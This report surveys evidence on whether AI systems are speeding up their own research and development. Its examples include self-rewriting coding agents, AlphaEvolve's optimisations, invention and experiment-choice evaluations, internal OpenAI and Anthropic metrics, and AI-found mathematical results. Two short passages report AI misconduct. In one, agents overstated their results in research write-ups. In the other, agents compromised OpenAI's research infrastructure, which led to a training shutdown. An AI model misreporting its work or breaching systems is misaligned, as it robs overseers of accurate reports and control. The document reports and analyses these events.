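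*From Grind to Grasp* calls it positive recursive gain when an AI system's successor can make a comparable further improvement with less work. The system must also have helped produce that successor, so that changing some part of the system would have changed how the successor came about.

Suppose a system needs 1,000 hours of chip time to find a change that makes training 10% cheaper, and its successor includes that change. The successor passes if it finds a further 10% saving in 900 hours, but fails if it needs 1,100, even if it beats the first system on every benchmark.

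In Eth and Davidson's example of accelerating progress, each doubling of software efficiency takes more research papers than the last but less time on the same chips, because every doubling halves the chip time a paper needs. The gain is therefore recursive if we measure work in chip time, but not if we measure it in papers. With a fixed supply of chips, recursive gain measured in chip time is the same as accelerating progress.

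*From Grind to Grasp* also recommends counting human work separately from machine work, because the two can move in opposite directions. One improvement might take 100 hours of researchers' time and 1,000 hours of chip time, while the next takes 50 and 5,000. If researchers' time was holding up the project, progress speeds up despite the fivefold rise in chip time, until chips become the limit.

The research roadmap *What Improves, Who Drives It* describes a round of improvement with a formula:

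Xₖ₊₁ = Iₖ(Xₖ; Φₖ)

X is the thing that changes, Φ is the feedback, and I is the "improver", which proposes, tests and applies the changes. The roadmap sorts research on self-improving systems into seven stages. In the first six, researchers improve or automate something other than the improver, such as the model, the software around it, its training tasks or the feedback. Only the seventh is about changing the improver. A fixed improver can produce better systems round after round without getting any better at improving them, so rising scores do not establish a recursive gain. To establish one, researchers would have to compare improvers from successive generations, and few of the best-known results include this comparison.

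### Programs that rewrite themselves

Jenny Zhang and colleagues made a partial comparison of this kind in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and a program that gives the model tools and instructions. The agent can rewrite the program but not the model. Each round has four steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier versions, favouring versions with high scores and few descendants.
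2. A language model reads the records of programming tasks that the parent failed and suggests a new feature.
3. The parent writes that feature into a copy of its own code.
4. The new version attempts a set of programming tasks. It joins the archive if it can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

After 80 rounds, the best version of the agent solved 50% of a set of SWE-bench tasks, up from 20% for the starting version. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Many of the changes were practical ones a human programmer might make, such as having the agent view part of a file instead of all of it, or try several solutions and pick the best. The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

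Zhang and colleagues also ran two restricted versions of the system to find out which parts mattered.

| Version | Restriction | Best SWE-bench score, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | None | 50% |
| Fixed improver | The starting version makes all the changes, so better versions never write their own successors | 39% |
| No archive | Each round builds only on the latest version | 23% |

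Without the archive, the system gained only three points. In the full run, some ancestors of the best version scored worse than their own parents. Such drops would stop a search that accepts only improvements, but with the archive they only delayed the system.

The comparison with the fixed improver is the one that bears on recursive gain. Over the same number of rounds, the full system gained 30 points and the fixed improver gained 19, which suggests that later versions were better than the first at making improvements. The evidence is fairly thin. If each score comes from 200 tasks, the 11-point gap is only a little more than twice its standard error. The comparison also gives one total for the whole run, so it does not show whether the advantage grew, held steady or disappeared over the generations. The language model stayed the same throughout, which limited what better tools and instructions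 could achieve.

In *Huxley-Gödel Machine* (2025), Wenyi Wang and colleagues found that an agent's own benchmark score was a poor guide to how well its descendants would do. Their system chooses which agents to modify by the results of all their descendants, and it produced better agents than the Darwin Gödel Machine with less computation. Benchmark scores alone are therefore an unreliable measure of progress towards an intelligence explosion, since the highest-scoring system in one generation may not lead to further improvements.

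*Hyperagents* (2026) describes a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine in which the agent can also rewrite the procedure for deciding what to change, which people had fixed in the original. The agent added a lasting memory and a way to track its results. These additions carried over to new kinds of task, where they produced better agents than the starting procedure did. This is fairly direct evidence of a recursive gain, although the chain of improvements was short and all the tasks were scored automatically.

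### Faster training and better use of chips

Programs that rewrite their own tools improve only a small part of an AI system. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) worked on the expensive parts. It uses Gemini, the company's language model, to propose changes to a program, scores each new version automatically, and includes the best versions in the next request to the model. Google DeepMind reported several savings:

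- A better rule for assigning jobs to machines recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources.
- A faster routine for multiplying matrices runs 23% faster than the old one, which cut the time needed to train Gemini by 1%.
- Changes to a routine for the attention step, in which a language model relates each word to the others, made it up to 32.5% faster.

The second saving creates a feedback loop, because Gemini helped to speed up its own training. But the saving is only 1%, and training would need 69 such savings in a row to become twice as fast. If Google used the saved time to look for the next 1%, a search that would have taken 100 days would take 99. Google DeepMind called the gains moderate and said that each round of the feedback loop takes months.

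AlphaEvolve made one routine 23% faster but cut training time by only 1%, because that routine accounts for only part of a training run. Even a perfect version of it would save a limited amount of time. AlphaEvolve can move on to other routines, but the savings from each are also limited, and engineers have usually already optimised the ones that take the most time.

AlphaEvolve saved more human work than machine work. Optimising a routine of this kind used to take expert engineers weeks or months, but took days of automated experiments with AlphaEvolve. So an engineer can attempt many more small improvements, which matters a great deal if most progress comes from small steps.

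TTT-Discover, a 2026 system, keeps training its model on its own attempts while working on a problem. It wrote a version of a routine used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, that ran more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task found its strategy "similar to the current best humans, but executed better".

People have made deeper changes of this kind. In the nanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible, a single new training method called Muon cut the best time by 21% in October 2024, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Developers have since used Muon to train much larger models. According to the contest's public record, AI systems helped with four later improvements.

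### Finding a new method

Making a known routine faster is a different task from inventing a method like Muon. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes InnovationEval, an Epoch AI experiment that tests invention. The researchers chose a recent human invention that the models had never seen, a training technique called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They asked AI agents to find a technique that improved training as much as SDPO did.

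The best attempt, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the gain from SDPO, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The agents had thousands of dollars' worth of computing time for experiments, so a lack of computing power is unlikely to explain the whole shortfall.

Two newer models that already knew about SDPO did better, but they did not fully match it either, so knowing roughly what the better method was was not enough to build it. The agents also overstated their results in their write-ups. A company that relied on such reports to choose changes for its next model could adopt some that do nothing or do harm.

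One invention is a small sample, and the comparison is biased against the models because SDPO is a human project that succeeded. Many human projects fail and never lead to a paper. Nobody knows how often a human team with the same budget, and no knowledge of SDPO, would find something as good. The result shows that this step was out of reach for two models on one budget, but not that models cannot invent training methods.

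In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the broader task of investigating the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power for each question, and the papers' human authors then judged their work.

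The agents completed all the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors firmly rejected both results. A second model with different supporting software failed in the same way. The judges had already spent months on these questions and may have favoured approaches like their own. But that preference alone would not easily explain why the engineering was competent and the research was weak.

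*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article about the same two cases, reports that agents in recent benchmarks make progress on tasks where success is easy to verify. That fits Reed's argument about the limits of training in a data centre. It also suggests that agents would be most useful first for lowering numbers that anyone can measure, which is a lot of AI research.

Models are already better than people at choosing experiments, a skill that falls somewhere between engineering and invention. In *TasteVal* (2026), Jaffe and Sherburn gave eight open-ended AI research tasks to models and to 24 human experts. Each model or expert designed the experiments and drew the conclusions, while the same coding agent ran the experiments for everyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best expert attempt on each task.

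This is one of the more important results for an intelligence explosion, because computing power for experiments is the input most likely to run short. A company that learns as much from one experiment as it used to learn from 2.3 effectively has 2.3 times as many chips for research. With ρ at −0.2 in the production function, that would raise the ceiling on research output from 32 to about 74 times the starting pace.

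Jaffe and Sherburn also found that this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate it would grow 16-fold in a year. The trend must end eventually, because the most efficient choice possible is to run only the experiment that gives the answer. How much further efficiency can rise depends on how many unnecessary experiments researchers now run, and results from the eight tasks are not enough to estimate that for a whole company.

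### Inside the companies

Experiments like these test one ability at a time. AI companies can observe whether all the abilities together speed up their research, but they choose what to publish.

According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), the company's research staff worked more total hours than its coding agents before June. By mid-August, the agents worked 3.1 working days for every day of human work. Researchers used them mostly to write code, but increasingly to give technical help and monitor training runs. High-level planning made up only a tiny share of the agents' output.

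OpenAI's November report, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates how often agents finish a task without human intervention.

| Tasks that would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also varied with the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code for running models and serving them to users.

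These rates imply that agents still need people for any project of ordinary length. If a project consists of five tasks in a row, each with an independent 46% chance of success, agents will finish it without help about 2% of the time. In March the figure would have been 0.06%, so doubling the success rate on single tasks makes success on the whole project 32 times as likely. Small gains in reliability could therefore lead quite suddenly to agents that complete whole projects.

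EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do, so the success rates do not isolate changes in ability. The rates also concern tasks of a fixed length, and doing the same tasks more reliably is not a recursive gain. If the next improvement to a model requires longer or harder tasks than the last one, the work per improvement could rise even while every rate in the table goes up.

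The agents are doing more work, too. At OpenAI's list prices, the median researcher used a little over $600 worth of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 in October, partly because of a shift to more expensive models. Still, human work per improvement seems to be falling while total machine work rises. OpenAI has not published enough to tell whether machine work per improvement has gone up or down.

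OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount, or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means six people with agents can do the work of ten without them, so the agents multiply the team's labour by about 1.7. That is far below the four- to ninefold speed-up Cotra estimates for Anthropic. The companies may really differ, but people are also bad at answering hypothetical questions about losing colleagues.

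In September 2026, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. If Claude did that 26% instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. A larger speed-up would require Claude to help substantially with the work that people still lead.

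Anthropic also reports that its staff added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has examined what this implies about the speed of research. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time on code, and every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If AI made coding instant, researchers could spend all their time on the other work and complete twice as many projects, which would require only twice as much code.

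An eightfold rise is more than this model allows. Either AI has sped up the other work too, or researchers now use more code for each project. The second is plausible, since people use more of anything that becomes easier to produce. Some of the extra code may contribute little. If code and other work matter equally and can partly replace each other (ρ = 0), eight times the code with the same amount of other work would give 2.8 times the output. Kwa notes that some colleagues at METR disagree with his assumptions.

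METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best measure of the whole loop because it tracks how fast the models improve instead of how busy the researchers are. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR used Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4. To explain the difference, METR suggests that the index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

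Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is the most direct evidence available on whether the next few steps are within reach, but it covers one year at one company and concerns well-defined tasks. Measurement may also become less reliable as models improve, since Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

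AI systems can also slow their developers down. On 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August, the company restricted work on its Astra model because of concerns about the model's hacking ability. Computing power for training experiments on Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week, but researchers shifted computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the drop. The restrictions delayed one line of research but left the rest of the company's training work running at almost the same scale.

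### Steps in mathematics that people had not found

In mathematics, a proof can show that a particular step exists, which even the best company figures cannot do. AI systems have recently found some mathematical steps that people had looked for without success.

AlphaEvolve made a small improvement in 2025, when it found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. The best previous method, which follows from work Volker Strassen published in 1969, needs 49. The saving is only 2%, but the method can be applied to blocks within larger matrices, so the advantage grows with their size.

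A proof does not necessarily make the next one easier. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that about 10,000 agents had worked for 88 hours and written about 130 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to prove a result about the equations that describe how fluids flow. *From Grind to Grasp* argues that such a proof helps later work only if it contains ideas or methods that others can reuse. In this case, a paper posted the next day used a language model to inspect the computer-checked version of the proof, and built on the theorem to prove a further result.

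OpenAI's results on the Fourier transform show how a series of improvements can both start and stop. The Fourier transform breaks a signal into its component frequencies, and engineers use it widely, including in audio and medical scanners. Since 1965, the standard algorithm, the fast Fourier transform, has processed n numbers in roughly n log n steps. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published AI-generated algorithms that take very slightly fewer steps, both for the Fourier transform and for multiplying large whole numbers. Most experts had believed n log n was the best possible for multiplication.

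The first improvement was tiny, but it showed that what looked like a barrier had been a delay. On 24 November, OpenAI published the full answer for the standard model of such calculations, in which a program may only add numbers together and multiply them by constants. The Fourier transform needs about n√(log n) operations, and no method can manage with fewer. For a million numbers, log n is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the new count is lower by a factor of 4.5. (These formulas leave out constant factors, which could cancel the advantage on a real computer.)

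A faster Fourier transform would do little for AI research itself, since language models spend most of their computation on multiplying matrices. But the episode shows that recent progress, or the lack of it, can mislead people about how much improvement remains. Six decades without progress gave people good reason to think that no further step existed, until the October result provided one. Seven weeks later, OpenAI proved that only constant factors remained to be gained within that model, which ruled out a long series of further improvements there.
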